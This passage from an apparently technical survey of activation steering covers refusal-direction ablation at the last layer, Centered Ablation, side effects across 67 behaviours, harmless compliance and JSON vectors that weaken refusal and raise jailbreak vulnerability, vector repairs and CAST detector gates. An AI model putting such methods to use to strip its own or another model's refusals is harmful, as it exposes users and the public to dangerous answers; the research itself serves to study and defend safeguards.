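More elaborate corrections don't always do better. In their preliminary experiments, LEACE didn't improve control over refusal and often made it worse. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) also criticise plain ablation for ignoring the baseline on harmless prompts. But they found that refusal didn't rise steadily with α in five models with weak safeguards, so the affine account may also be too simple.

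The correction adds no computation at run time because, as Gaintseva and colleagues point out, a developer can fold an affine edit into the model's weights. The edit is then permanently on for every user, so the baseline needs to be right.

### What ablation does at the last layer

In most of the network, nobody can calculate how an edit will affect the output, because later layers process it further. After the last layer, though, the model only rescales the activation to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. Dang and Ngo (*Centered Ablation*, 2026) used this to work out exactly what ablation does after the last layer.

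Let W stand for the output matrix combined with the fixed weights of the rescaling step, d for the number of entries in h, and ‖h‖ for its length. The scores are

scores(h) = √d · Wh / ‖h‖

Ablation at strength s, where s = 1 is full removal, replaces h with h − s·p·v. Multiplying by W gives Wh − s·p·Wv. The list Wv has one number per vocabulary token and doesn't depend on the input. Dang and Ngo call it the footprint, f. Since p/‖h‖ is the cosine of the angle between h and v, the new scores are

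scores(h′) = τ · [scores(h) − s·√d·cos(h, v)·f]

The factor τ comes from the change in the activation's length. It is positive and the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which token scores highest.

Addition amounts to a fixed bias inside the model, while last-layer ablation amounts to a fixed bias on the output scores, multiplied by a cosine. The footprint determines which tokens' probabilities change, and the input affects only how strongly and in which direction. Dang and Ngo used the formula to predict the first token of each edited answer and were right 96.1% of the time, although only 82.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

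An input escapes the edit only if its cosine is zero, and the shared component gets in the way of that. Dang and Ngo scale each harmless activation to the same size, average them, and scale the result to length one. Call this shared direction μ. Their overlap measure is

ω = |v·μ|

The average cosine on harmless text is then equal in size to ω times the average cosine between harmless activations and μ. Lowering the strength s doesn't make the edit more selective, because s scales the effect on harmless and harmful text by the same factor.

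In Llama-3.2-3B, where the overlap is 0.44, the cosine averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. Ablation therefore acted on harmless prompts almost as strongly as on harmful ones, but in the opposite direction.

The formula also suggests when text will collapse. The bias has to compete with the model's own preferences among tokens, so Dang and Ngo compare their sizes:

β = s·√d·|cos(h, v)|·σ(f) / σ(scores)

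Here σ is the standard deviation across the vocabulary. When this collapse index is far below 1, the ranking of tokens hardly changes. When it is about 1 or more, the footprint largely determines the ranking, so the same few tokens rank highest at every step and the text becomes repetitive. In Gemma-2-9B, ablation promoted tokens such as "AnchorStyles" and "EconPapers", which are fragments of code and web pages that don't belong in an answer.

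### Shifting the reference point or changing the direction

A developer can bring the average effect on harmless text to zero in two ways. Affine concept editing keeps the direction and shifts the reference point. Centered Ablation keeps the origin and changes the direction, by removing the part of v that lies along μ and rescaling what is left to length one:

v_c = (v − (v·μ)·μ) / √(1 − ω²)

As a toy example, suppose activations have two numbers, with harmless activations averaging (10, 0) and activations with the concept averaging (13, 4). The first number is the shared component, so μ = (1, 0). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which scales to the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8). The overlap between v and μ is 0.6, and the baseline is 6. Removing the shared part from v and rescaling gives v_c = (0, 1).

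| Activation | Plain ablation | Shifted reference point | Changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless, (10, 0) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Harmless with a larger shared component, (12, 0) | (7.7, −5.8) | (11.3, −1.0) | (12, 0) |
| Average with the concept, (13, 4) | (6.4, −4.8) | (10, 0) | (13, 0) |

Plain ablation moves the average harmless activation outside the range where harmless activations normally fall. Both corrections leave it unchanged. They differ in the second row, where a harmless input has an unusually large shared component. Shifting the reference point removes part of that surplus as if it were the concept, while changing the direction leaves the surplus intact.

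In exchange, the changed direction removes less of the concept. It acts on only √(1 − ω²) of the gap between the two averages, which is 4 out of 5 in the toy case and about 88% at the highest overlap Dang and Ngo measured. The leftover difference between (13, 0) and (10, 0) might matter at an earlier layer, but it doesn't at the last layer, where the model rescales both to the same activation before computing the scores.

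The average used for μ has to come from concept-absent inputs. When Dang and Ngo used the average of both sets instead, they lost most of the concept signal in two of the three models they checked.

### What happened to ordinary answers

Dang and Ngo tested eight chat models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using refusal as the target behaviour. They compared plain ablation with both corrections, all at the last layer and at full strength. They rebuilt each direction from six samples of prompts, which gave 144 combinations of model, method and sample. They developed the analysis on three models. For the other five, they recorded the overlap and a rough prediction before generating any text, and four of the predictions were right.

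For ordinary requests, they took 100 instructions that had not been used to build the directions. They counted an answer as rewritten if its text similarity to the unedited answer was below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Overlap ω | Rewritten, plain ablation | Rewritten, shifted reference point | Rewritten, Centered Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 59% | 61% | 60% |
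| Qwen3-4B | 0.03 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.13 | 68% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.32 | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.44 | 44% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 73% | 72% | 33% |

In the four models with an overlap above 0.3, Centered Ablation preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more ordinary answers than plain ablation. The other four had little overlap to remove, and the difference was at most 5 points. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the overlap and the gain was 0.98. A developer can compute the overlap from stored activations before generating any text.

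More surprisingly, ablation with the shifted reference point rewrote far more ordinary answers in both Llama models than plain ablation, which has no correction. Variation in the shared component, as in the second row of the toy table, explains some of this. Another likely reason is that Dang and Ngo measured the reference at the last token of the prompt, but the edit also acts on every token of the answer, where the baseline can differ.

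They checked this in three models by taking the ratio of how strongly each edit acts on harmful prompts to how strongly it acts on the tokens of harmless answers. A higher ratio means a more selective edit.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted reference point, measured at the end of the prompt | 14.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Shifted reference point, measured during answers | 15.7 | 14.8 | 3.4 |
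| Centered Ablation | 16.3 | 28.3 | 6.5 |

Measuring the reference during answers made the edit more than four times as selective in Llama-3.1-8B, but still only about half as selective as Centered Ablation. Much of the damage in the Llama models may therefore come from where the reference was measured. The ratios measure activations, so they don't show how many answers the better measurement would have preserved. Marshall and colleagues also edited a layer near the middle of the network, so these results don't test affine concept editing as they designed it.

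### Rewritten but not worse

Even with Centered Ablation, between 26% and 71% of ordinary answers came out substantially different. A small edit can have this effect because it is applied again at every token, and one different word early on can change everything after it. In Gemma-2-2B, Dang and Ngo calculated that Centered Ablation would change the first token of only about 4% of harmless answers, but 71% of full answers came out substantially different.

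Most of the rewriting did no visible harm. Dang and Ngo had another language model, Qwen3-8B, compare the edited and unedited answers in both orders, and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. Between 68% and 88% of comparisons were ties. In 23 of the 24 pairings of model and method, wins and losses differed by no more than 10 percentage points. The exception was the shifted reference point in Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answers lost 28% of comparisons and won 4.5%.

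Whether rewriting matters depends on the product. Someone chatting about holiday plans won't mind a different but equally good answer, but a company might if its software expects a fixed output format or its staff approved the unedited answers. An 8-billion-parameter judge could also miss a small factual error in an otherwise good answer.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, moved by at most 0.7 percentage points for every model and method, even for plain ablation in Gemma-2-2B, which rewrote 88% of ordinary answers. An MMLU answer depends only on which of four letters scores highest, and that can stay the same when most of a model's prose changes. Scores on school mathematics fell by at most 3 points, but that test covered only three of the models and 100 problems.

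### Collapse, and how judges score it

Under plain ablation, half of Gemma-2-9B's outputs collapsed into repetitive text. Centered Ablation cut this to 1%. Dang and Ngo detected collapse by compressing each output, since repetitive text compresses more than ordinary prose. They counted an output of at least 200 bytes as collapsed if it shrank to under a fifth of its length. Ordinary prose of that length shrinks to about half its length.

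These figures come from 240 harmful test prompts, so they don't measure the collapse rate on ordinary traffic. Under plain ablation, Gemma-2-9B's collapse index averaged 0.56 on harmless prompts and 1.03 on harmful ones. Centered Ablation lowered the average on harmless prompts to 0.04.

The index exceeded 1 only for Gemma-2-9B under plain ablation. In all other cases it was 0.90 or lower, and no more than 4.2% of outputs collapsed. A threshold of 1 is fragile because it rests on one model, and an index below 1 doesn't guarantee fluent text. At three quarters of full strength, Gemma-2-9B's index should have been about 0.77, but 20% of its outputs still collapsed.

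Collapsed text also misled the automated judges. Dang and Ngo gave the same 120 collapsed outputs to two widely used safety classifiers. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of them harmful, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3% harmful. On fluent outputs, the two largely agreed. With Llama Guard, plain ablation and Centered Ablation appeared to differ by 46 points in how often they led to harmful answers, but the difference disappeared once Dang and Ngo stopped counting collapsed text as harmful. Anyone using such a judge should filter out collapsed text first, or a broken model may look safe or dangerous depending on the classifier.

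### Strengthening a behaviour instead of removing it

The baseline matters just as much to a developer who wants more refusals. With a negative s, the operation enlarges an input's existing projection onto the refusal direction. In Gemma-2-9B, harmless prompts have a clearly positive cosine with that direction, so the operation pushes them towards refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, their cosine is negative, so it pushes them away from refusal.

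Dang and Ngo found the same pattern in over-refusal, which they measured on the safe prompts from XSTest, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Unedited, Gemma-2-9B refused 16% of them. Amplifying the plain direction at half strength raised this to 44%. At full strength, 91% of the model's fluent outputs were refusals, and 31% of all outputs collapsed. With the centred direction, the model refused 21% at full strength and 30% at double strength, and no outputs collapsed.

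In Llama-3.1-8B, the plain direction left over-refusal at about 6%, slightly below the unedited model's 7%, while the centred direction raised it to 14% at full strength. But the centred direction also strengthened refusal of harmful prompts more. Neither direction is better in every case, and the sign of the baseline gives some indication of which problem to expect.

### Other concepts and other layers

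Refusal is unusual because the first few words of an answer largely determine it. Dang and Ngo repeated the analysis with four emotions in short stories, and the overlap again predicted how much Centered Ablation would reduce the effect on text without the target emotion. For all four emotions, Centered Ablation lowered the share of ordinary answers that were rewritten in Gemma-2-9B, in one case from 66% to 32%.

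The overlap depends on both the model and the concept, so a developer who measures it for one concept can't assume it will be similar for another. In Qwen2.5-3B, it was 0.13 for refusal and 0.33 for happiness. In stories about other emotions, plain ablation of happiness would have changed the next token at 37% of positions, while Centered Ablation would have changed it at 13%.

Removing the emotions themselves mostly failed. Averaged over three emotions, Centered Ablation at triple strength removed 60% of the emotion's vocabulary, but the share of stories that a judge still matched to the emotion fell by only 19 points. It also rewrote 53% to 62% of unrelated answers. If a concept has only a small cosine with every direction that leaves harmless text alone, the edit has little effect on the concept. Under the formula, raising the strength s doesn't help, because it multiplies that small effect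 and any remaining effect on harmless text by the same factor.

This mathematics applies only to the last layer. At earlier layers, where developers more often steer, attention spreads the edit to other tokens and the later layers transform it, so no such formula exists. The mathematics also assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Many chatbots sample among likely tokens instead, and then the factor τ also matters, because it makes the choice slightly more or less random.

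A developer can easily measure the baseline at any layer by running a few hundred ordinary requests and averaging the projections on both the prompt and answer tokens. They can then compare the baseline with the gap between the concept-present and concept-absent averages. If the baseline is a twentieth of the gap, plain ablation and the corrected form will do nearly the same thing. If it is half the gap or more, plain ablation will shift activations on ordinary inputs a long way, and the developer should correct for the baseline before testing anything else.

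## Side effects on behaviours nobody aimed at

A steering vector may change behaviour unrelated to its purpose, even if a developer corrects for the baseline, chooses a modest strength and checks that ordinary answers still read well. On an input that lacks the target concept, these side effects are the edit's only effects. One reason they occur is that a vector also captures unintended differences between the two sets of examples used to make it. For instance, people who write examples of concise answers will probably leave out caveats and illustrations too. Later layers may also use the same part of the activation for several behaviours.

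### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Most steering studies check a few side effects that the researchers thought of in advance. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, published in August 2026, Ong, Sim and colleagues drew up a list of 67 behaviours and measured how steering each one affected all the others. The list runs from using analogies and documenting code to showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They tested Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and made each vector by subtracting averages over about 50 pairs of prompts. For each vector, they did the following:

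1. Find the widest range of strengths at which perplexity rises by no more than 20% and the text doesn't become repetitive.
2. Generate answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four times each. The prompts come in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a supplied document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.
3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
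4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores against the strength, then average the slopes over the prompts.

The average slope times the width of the range gives the total change in score. The measurements took about 128,000 answers per model. The first step excludes strengths that damage the text, so the results are mostly not due to the general decline caused by pushing activations outside their normal range.

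Ong and colleagues counted side effects only for vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, which were 47 to 52 in each model. In 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, steering one behaviour changed the other by more than chance would explain, which amounts to 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which a user might not notice in a single behaviour, but a few were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies raised the score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody asked for) by 1.09 points.

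Some vectors also affected more behaviours than others. In the same model, steering with the initiative vector changed 36 other behaviours, while steering with the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the side effects come from what a vector represents rather than from the disturbance to the activations alone. But the check covered only six combinations, and *The Rogue Scalpel* reported weaker refusal with random vectors, so random directions may still cause harm at some strengths or on some prompts.

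All these scores depend on a language model's judgement. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A human rater, who was one of the researchers, agreed well with the judge on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

### One trade-off behind most of the changes

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Some vectors make the model elaborate more, which raises initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation and lowers punchiness and minimal answers, while others make it terse and have the opposite effects. We can reproduce most of the table of effects by giving each vector one number for how far it pushes towards elaboration and each behaviour one number for how strongly it responds, then multiplying the two.

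Answer length accounts for at most 19% of this coupling. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours don't explain it either, since the strongest shared pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance when Ong and colleagues scored unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours.

A developer with a new vector should therefore check first whether it makes answers more or less elaborate. But this check can miss safety problems, because a vector can change what the model refuses without changing how detailed its answers are. In the two Gemma models, the pattern accounted for only about 40% of the effects (measured by their squared size) on four core safety behaviours, compared with 60% in Qwen.

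### Why similar directions are a poor warning

Before steering with a new vector, it seems sensible to compare it with vectors for behaviours that must not change. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A developer might find that the cosine between a conciseness vector and the refusal direction is close to zero, and conclude that steering for conciseness won't affect refusal.

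Side effects between two behaviours often depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, has the same value in both directions, so it can't correctly predict both effects for such a pair.

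In an invented example, activations have two numbers, one for detail and one for hedging. The thoroughness vector is (2, 1), because thorough answers contain more detail and a few more caveats. The uncertainty vector is (−1, 2), because hesitant answers hedge more and go into less detail. Adding the thoroughness vector raises hedging by 1, and adding the uncertainty vector lowers detail by 1. The two vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero and does not reveal either effect.

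Most coupled pairs have matching signs, so asymmetry is only part of the problem. Ong and colleagues used cosine similarity to predict the effects for held-out behaviours, and it explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. The best version differed between models, and a developer could only identify it by measuring the side effects first.

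### Forecasting from unsteered answers

Ong and colleagues also devised a forecast that needs no steering. It treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently:

1. Collect between about 1,300 and 2,000 ordinary answers from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the layer where the vector will go in, and again four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour j, train a linear probe rⱼ that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
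3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. This approximates what the layers in between do to a vector.
4. For a steering vector vᵢ, compute the predicted effect on behaviour j as (W·vᵢ)·rⱼ. A positive number predicts more of the behaviour and a negative number predicts less.

In the invented example, leaving out W, the probe for hedging is (0, 1) and the probe for detail is (1, 0). The forecast correctly gives (2, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 for the effect of thoroughness on hedging and (−1, 2)·(1, 0) = −1 for the effect of uncertainty on detail. These effects can have opposite signs because each behaviour has one direction for steering and another for detection.

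Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on the 37 to 46 behaviours per model whose probes worked reasonably well. They took the 10% of predictions with the largest predicted effects and checked whether the behaviour changed in the predicted direction. It did in 68% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, 78% for Gemma-3-12B and 71% for Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right in 50% to 58% of cases.

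Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well on this test, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences could be due to chance. The forecast is more clearly better at ranking a vector's side effects overall, and it also works for behaviours without a usable steering vector of their own. Even so, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of a new vector was only 0.35 to 0.39.

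The forecast is also poor at finding the biggest effects, as its top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the largest tenth of actual effects. How much a behaviour changes depends mainly on the behaviour, since almost any vector easily disturbs some of them. Ranking behaviours by how much they had changed under other vectors found the biggest effects more often than the forecast did.

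The most accurate way to predict a new vector's side effects was to copy those measured for the most similar vector already tested, which gave a correlation of 0.47 to 0.52. So cosine similarity is useful for finding a comparable vector in a developer's own records. A developer without such records can use the forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but it misses too much to justify approving a vector on the forecast alone.

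### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

A changed tone is usually a nuisance, but a loss of refusal can be dangerous. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that vectors taken from models fine-tuned on unsafe material in one field can cause misbehaviour in unrelated fields. But a vector made entirely from harmless data can cause similar trouble.

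In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tried two vectors that a company might plausibly want. They made one, a compliance vector intended to reduce over-refusal, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying start to an answer. They made the other from 400 prompts, with and without a request for JSON, a structured format that software can read.

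Both vectors did their job. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1% in Gemma-7B-it, and valid JSON rose from 61% to 74% of outputs in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Refusals of harmful requests also fell in every model:

| Model | Harmful requests refused, unsteered | With the compliance vector | With the JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 86% | 30% | 83% |
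| Gemma-7B-it | 90% | 68% | 85% |

Xiong and colleagues also counted harmful answers to 400 direct requests from another benchmark, because a model can refuse less often without giving dangerous answers. The compliance vector raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both vectors also made the models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get round refusals.

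The result for compliance probably overstates the risk of careful steering. Xiong and colleagues edited nine layers at once, and they looked for a low refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful requests when they chose the steering strength, whereas a developer would want to keep that rate high. The refusal rates also depend on the judge. The table's judge, a language model trained for this task, counted 86% of the unsteered Llama-3 answers as refusals, while a smaller classifier counted only 25%. But by both judges' counts, each vector lowered the refusal rate in each model.

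The JSON result is smaller but more surprising, because asking for a format has nothing to do with safety. The method set every activation's projection to the average for prompts that ask for JSON. Steering to a fixed target value can therefore weaken refusal, just as adding a fixed shift can.

Xiong and colleagues think the damage happens in the first few words. A model that begins with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that begins with "Sure" or an opening bracket usually goes on to answer. They found that the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities differed most at the first few tokens. They also found that the vectors moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones, but this evidence is weaker because it relies partly on a two-dimensional picture of the activations that distorts distances. If the model refuses when some score w·h is high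 enough, adding s·v changes that score by s·(w·v), which can be negative whatever the vector was built to do.

A later version of *Steering Externalities*, presented at ICML, reports that steering vectors for truthfulness and better reasoning can also weaken safeguards.

As a possible remedy, Xiong and colleagues made a new compliance vector from 50 harmless prompts paired with compliant answers and 50 harmful prompts paired with refusals. With this vector, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 5% of direct requests, compared with 36% with the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. But the model refused only 2% of harmless requests without steering, and the new vector lowered that to 1%, so the test hardly shows whether the safer vector can still fix over-refusal in a model that has a lot of it.

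### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, attribute such side effects to the overlap between a steering vector and the refusal direction. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For each vector, they measured how quickly the rate of harmful answers changed as steering strength increased, and compared this to the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

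The cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest. Vectors that pointed against refusal made the model less safe, while vectors that pointed toward it made the model safer but could increase over-refusal. Within the Qwen family, the same cosine had a larger effect in larger models.

Ong and colleagues found no evidence that vectors with a higher cosine with the refusal direction cause more refusal. The correlations between cosine and refusal across vectors were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in their three models. With about 50 vectors per model, these results are compatible with zero correlation but not with the moderate positive correlation a developer would need to use the cosine as a safety check.

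The two studies differ enough that both results could be right. Li and colleagues report the 85% to 91% for one type of jailbreak, which they chose because it showed the effect most clearly. Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts, used no jailbreaks, and used only steering strengths that did not degrade the text. Most of the vectors also differed, and Qwen2.5-7B was the only model both studies tested.

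Li and colleagues' own follow-up also counts against overlap as a full explanation. They removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction:

v′ = v − (v·r)·r

Here r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one. If the overlap caused most of the damage, removing it should have undone most of the damage. In the five larger models, the average change in harmful answers shrank by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, and that later layers can recreate the part they removed. It is also possible that another part of the vector does the damage and the overlap mostly correlates with that part.

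A vector that points strongly against refusal is therefore a concern, especially in a larger model. But a vector with a cosine near zero may still affect refusal, so the developer still has to measure refusal with steering switched on.

### Finding the harmful part and removing it

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, offer a repair that doesn't require knowing the refusal direction. They use the same subtraction as above, but with a learned r, and then rescale the vector to its original length. They keep the model's weights fixed and train r so that removing it minimizes a measure of lost refusal, subject to two constraints.

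The measure of lost refusal uses a short list R of tokens that are common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". For each of the first four tokens of an answer to a harmful prompt, it is

D = Σ p(t)·log(p(t)/q(t)), summed over the tokens t in R

where p is the unsteered model's probability and q is the steered model's. D is positive when steering makes refusal words less likely, and it can become negative when steering makes them more likely.

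One constraint keeps the repaired vector's output close to the original vector's on prompts about the target behaviour, within a set tolerance. The other uses the refusal measure to require that refusal words become no more likely on benign neighbours than they are without steering. During training, each constraint has a weight that grows while the constraint is violated and shrinks while it holds, so the developer doesn't have to balance the three aims by hand. Training takes about 90 minutes on one large GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model.

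Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers across the three vectors and seven kinds of prompt, six of them jailbreaks.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
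| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked on types of jailbreak that weren't in the training data. On average, the repaired vectors kept 88% of the intended effect in Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it in the other two models. Scores on four capability benchmarks mostly stayed within a few points of the original vectors', although instruction-following fell by about 5 points in one case.

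In both Qwen models, the repair lowered harmful answers below the unsteered rate, so it did more than cancel the damage. Its objective rewards any extra refusal that the constraints allow, so it matters how much over-refusal it adds. On ordinary instructions, the repair raised refusals by at most half a percentage point over the original vector. On the safe prompts from XSTest, the largest increase was 4.2 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of that increase reversed a side effect of the original vectors, which had lowered over-refusal in that model by 2 to 6 points. No repaired vector raised over-refusal by more than 3.2 points over the unsteered model.

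When Li and Kasneci dropped the constraint on over-refusal for the corrigibility vector in Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers fell by another 1.4 points, but over-refusal rose by 15 points. When they also dropped the other constraint, over-refusal was 50 points higher than in the unsteered model. The harmful part of the vector can therefore be separated only if the training includes constraints that protect specific behaviours.

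A developer also needs a separate repair for each vector. The learned directions for the three behaviours were related but not identical, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B. The original vector had raised the rate of harmful answers by 10.6 points. Without the average direction, it still raised the rate by 4.7 points, whereas a repair trained for that vector brought the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's.

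### Side effects beyond refusal

The repair protects refusal, but nothing in its training protects other behaviours, such as honesty or political neutrality. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) examined these wider effects with 17 datasets in seven areas: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity (honesty and factual accuracy) and normative judgement (morality and political views). It tested five methods (directional ablation, affine concept editing and three kinds of addition) on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

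They call the unintended change "entanglement" and measure it over the n datasets outside the area they steered:

entanglement = √( (1/n) · Σ (score with steering − score without)² )

Squaring stops gains on one dataset from cancelling losses on another. It also counts accidental improvements as entanglement, so a high value means that behaviour changed, but not necessarily that it got worse.

Social behaviours and normative judgement changed most, whichever area Siu and colleagues steered. The social behaviours include flattering the user, favouring the developer's brand and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Average entanglement in the worst-affected area exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and was around 5% in the other two models. For reasoning, it stayed below 2% in every case. A developer who tests a steered model only on reasoning questions therefore measures side effects where they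 are smallest.

Steering toward the same goal can also have opposite side effects in different models. Steering against hallucinations that contradict the supplied text made Gemma-2-2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama-3.1-8B's more right-leaning. Steering Llama only under certain conditions still made it more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

Ablation had no general advantage over addition. For reducing bias, directional ablation gave 5 to 7 units of intended effect per unit of entanglement in all three models, while one form of addition gave from 1.4 units in Llama to 8.7 in Qwen. For reducing hallucination, ablation gave less than half a unit in Llama and Qwen, and it made hallucination worse in Gemma.

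## Intervening only when a detector fires

Most of the damage described above came from edits that ran on every input. A developer can instead run a detector first and edit the model's activations only on requests that set it off. On all other requests, the activations are unchanged, and so are the model's answers.

The harm a gated edit does to inputs that lack the concept depends on how often the gate fires on them and what the edit does when it fires. Suppose applying a refusal vector on every harmless request makes a model refuse 90% of them. If a gate fires on only 2% of harmless requests, the vector causes refusals on about 1.8% of all harmless requests.

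Gated addition changes an activation to

h′ = h + g·s·v

where s is the strength, v is the steering vector, and g is 1 if the test passes and 0 if it doesn't. To set it up, a developer needs to:

1. Build v from examples that differ in behaviour, such as refusing and complying. In this setting v is often called the behaviour vector.
2. Build a second direction, the condition vector c, from prompts that differ in content, such as harmful and harmless ones.
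3. Choose a layer at which to compare the activation with c, and a threshold for the comparison.
4. Choose the layers at which to add v, preferably later ones, so that the test reads activations that nobody has edited yet.
5. At run time, measure the prompt and add v only if the test passes.

The two vectors are separate because v captures how the model answers and c captures what the user asked. A developer can also reuse one refusal vector with many conditions, such as requests for legal advice or sexual content.

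### How CAST builds its vectors

Most later papers on gated steering compare their methods with Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*.

To build the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and attached 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant answer. For example, "Explain dark matter" might continue with "Sorry I can't" in one version and "Sure! Let me" in the other. All the combinations gave 10,000 pairs. They averaged the activations over the attached words only, so the vector mostly reflects the difference between refusing and complying.

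For the condition vector, they had a language model write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, 4,050 in all, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the activations over every token of the prompt.

They then subtracted the overall mean from all the activations and took the first principal component, the direction along which the examples vary most. This direction doesn't always separate the two groups. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts average +3 and −3 on one axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and both groups vary with prompt length along a second axis, with a standard deviation of 5. The variance is 10 on the first axis and 25 on the second, so the first principal component represents prompt length. A developer who uses this method should check that the component separates the groups.

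### A similarity score that ignores sign

CAST scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation and that activation's projection onto c. With c scaled to length one and p = h·c, the projected vector is p·c, and the score is

h·(p·c) / (‖h‖·|p|) = p² / (‖h‖·|p|) = |p| / ‖h‖

The score is an absolute value, so an activation far along c gets the same score as one equally far in the opposite direction.

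The worked example from the first section shows how much accuracy a detector can lose by ignoring the sign of the projection. Harmless requests had an average projection of −4 and harmful ones +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If all activations have about the same length, a test that keeps the sign, with its threshold at −1, is right about 99.9% of the time on both groups. Without the sign, the typical sizes are 4 and 2, and the best threshold is roughly 3. A detector that fires below it catches 84% of harmful requests and misfires on 16% of harmless ones. If the averages were −3 and +3, no threshold on size would separate the two groups.

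In practice, Lee and colleagues first apply tanh to the projected vector, squeezing each number to between −1 and 1. The score is therefore not exactly |p|/‖h‖, but h and −h still get the same score.

The missing sign may be one reason the gate sometimes has to fire on low scores. Lee and colleagues used a search to set the direction of the comparison, and for harmfulness the result was "below the threshold" in three of seven models. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, which means the activation is nearly perpendicular to the condition vector. Unfamiliar harmless text might also meet that condition.

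*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describe the gate differently. Both give the test as the cosine with c itself, which keeps the sign, so a developer who copies CAST from a later description may build a different gate. The setting "smaller" in the original software is also easy to misread. It means that the threshold is smaller than the score, so the gate fires on high scores.

### Choosing the layer and threshold

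Lee and colleagues try many combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction, usually within the first half of the network, and keep the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful prompts on which the gate fires, FP the number of harmless prompts on which it fires, and FN the number of harmful prompts it misses.

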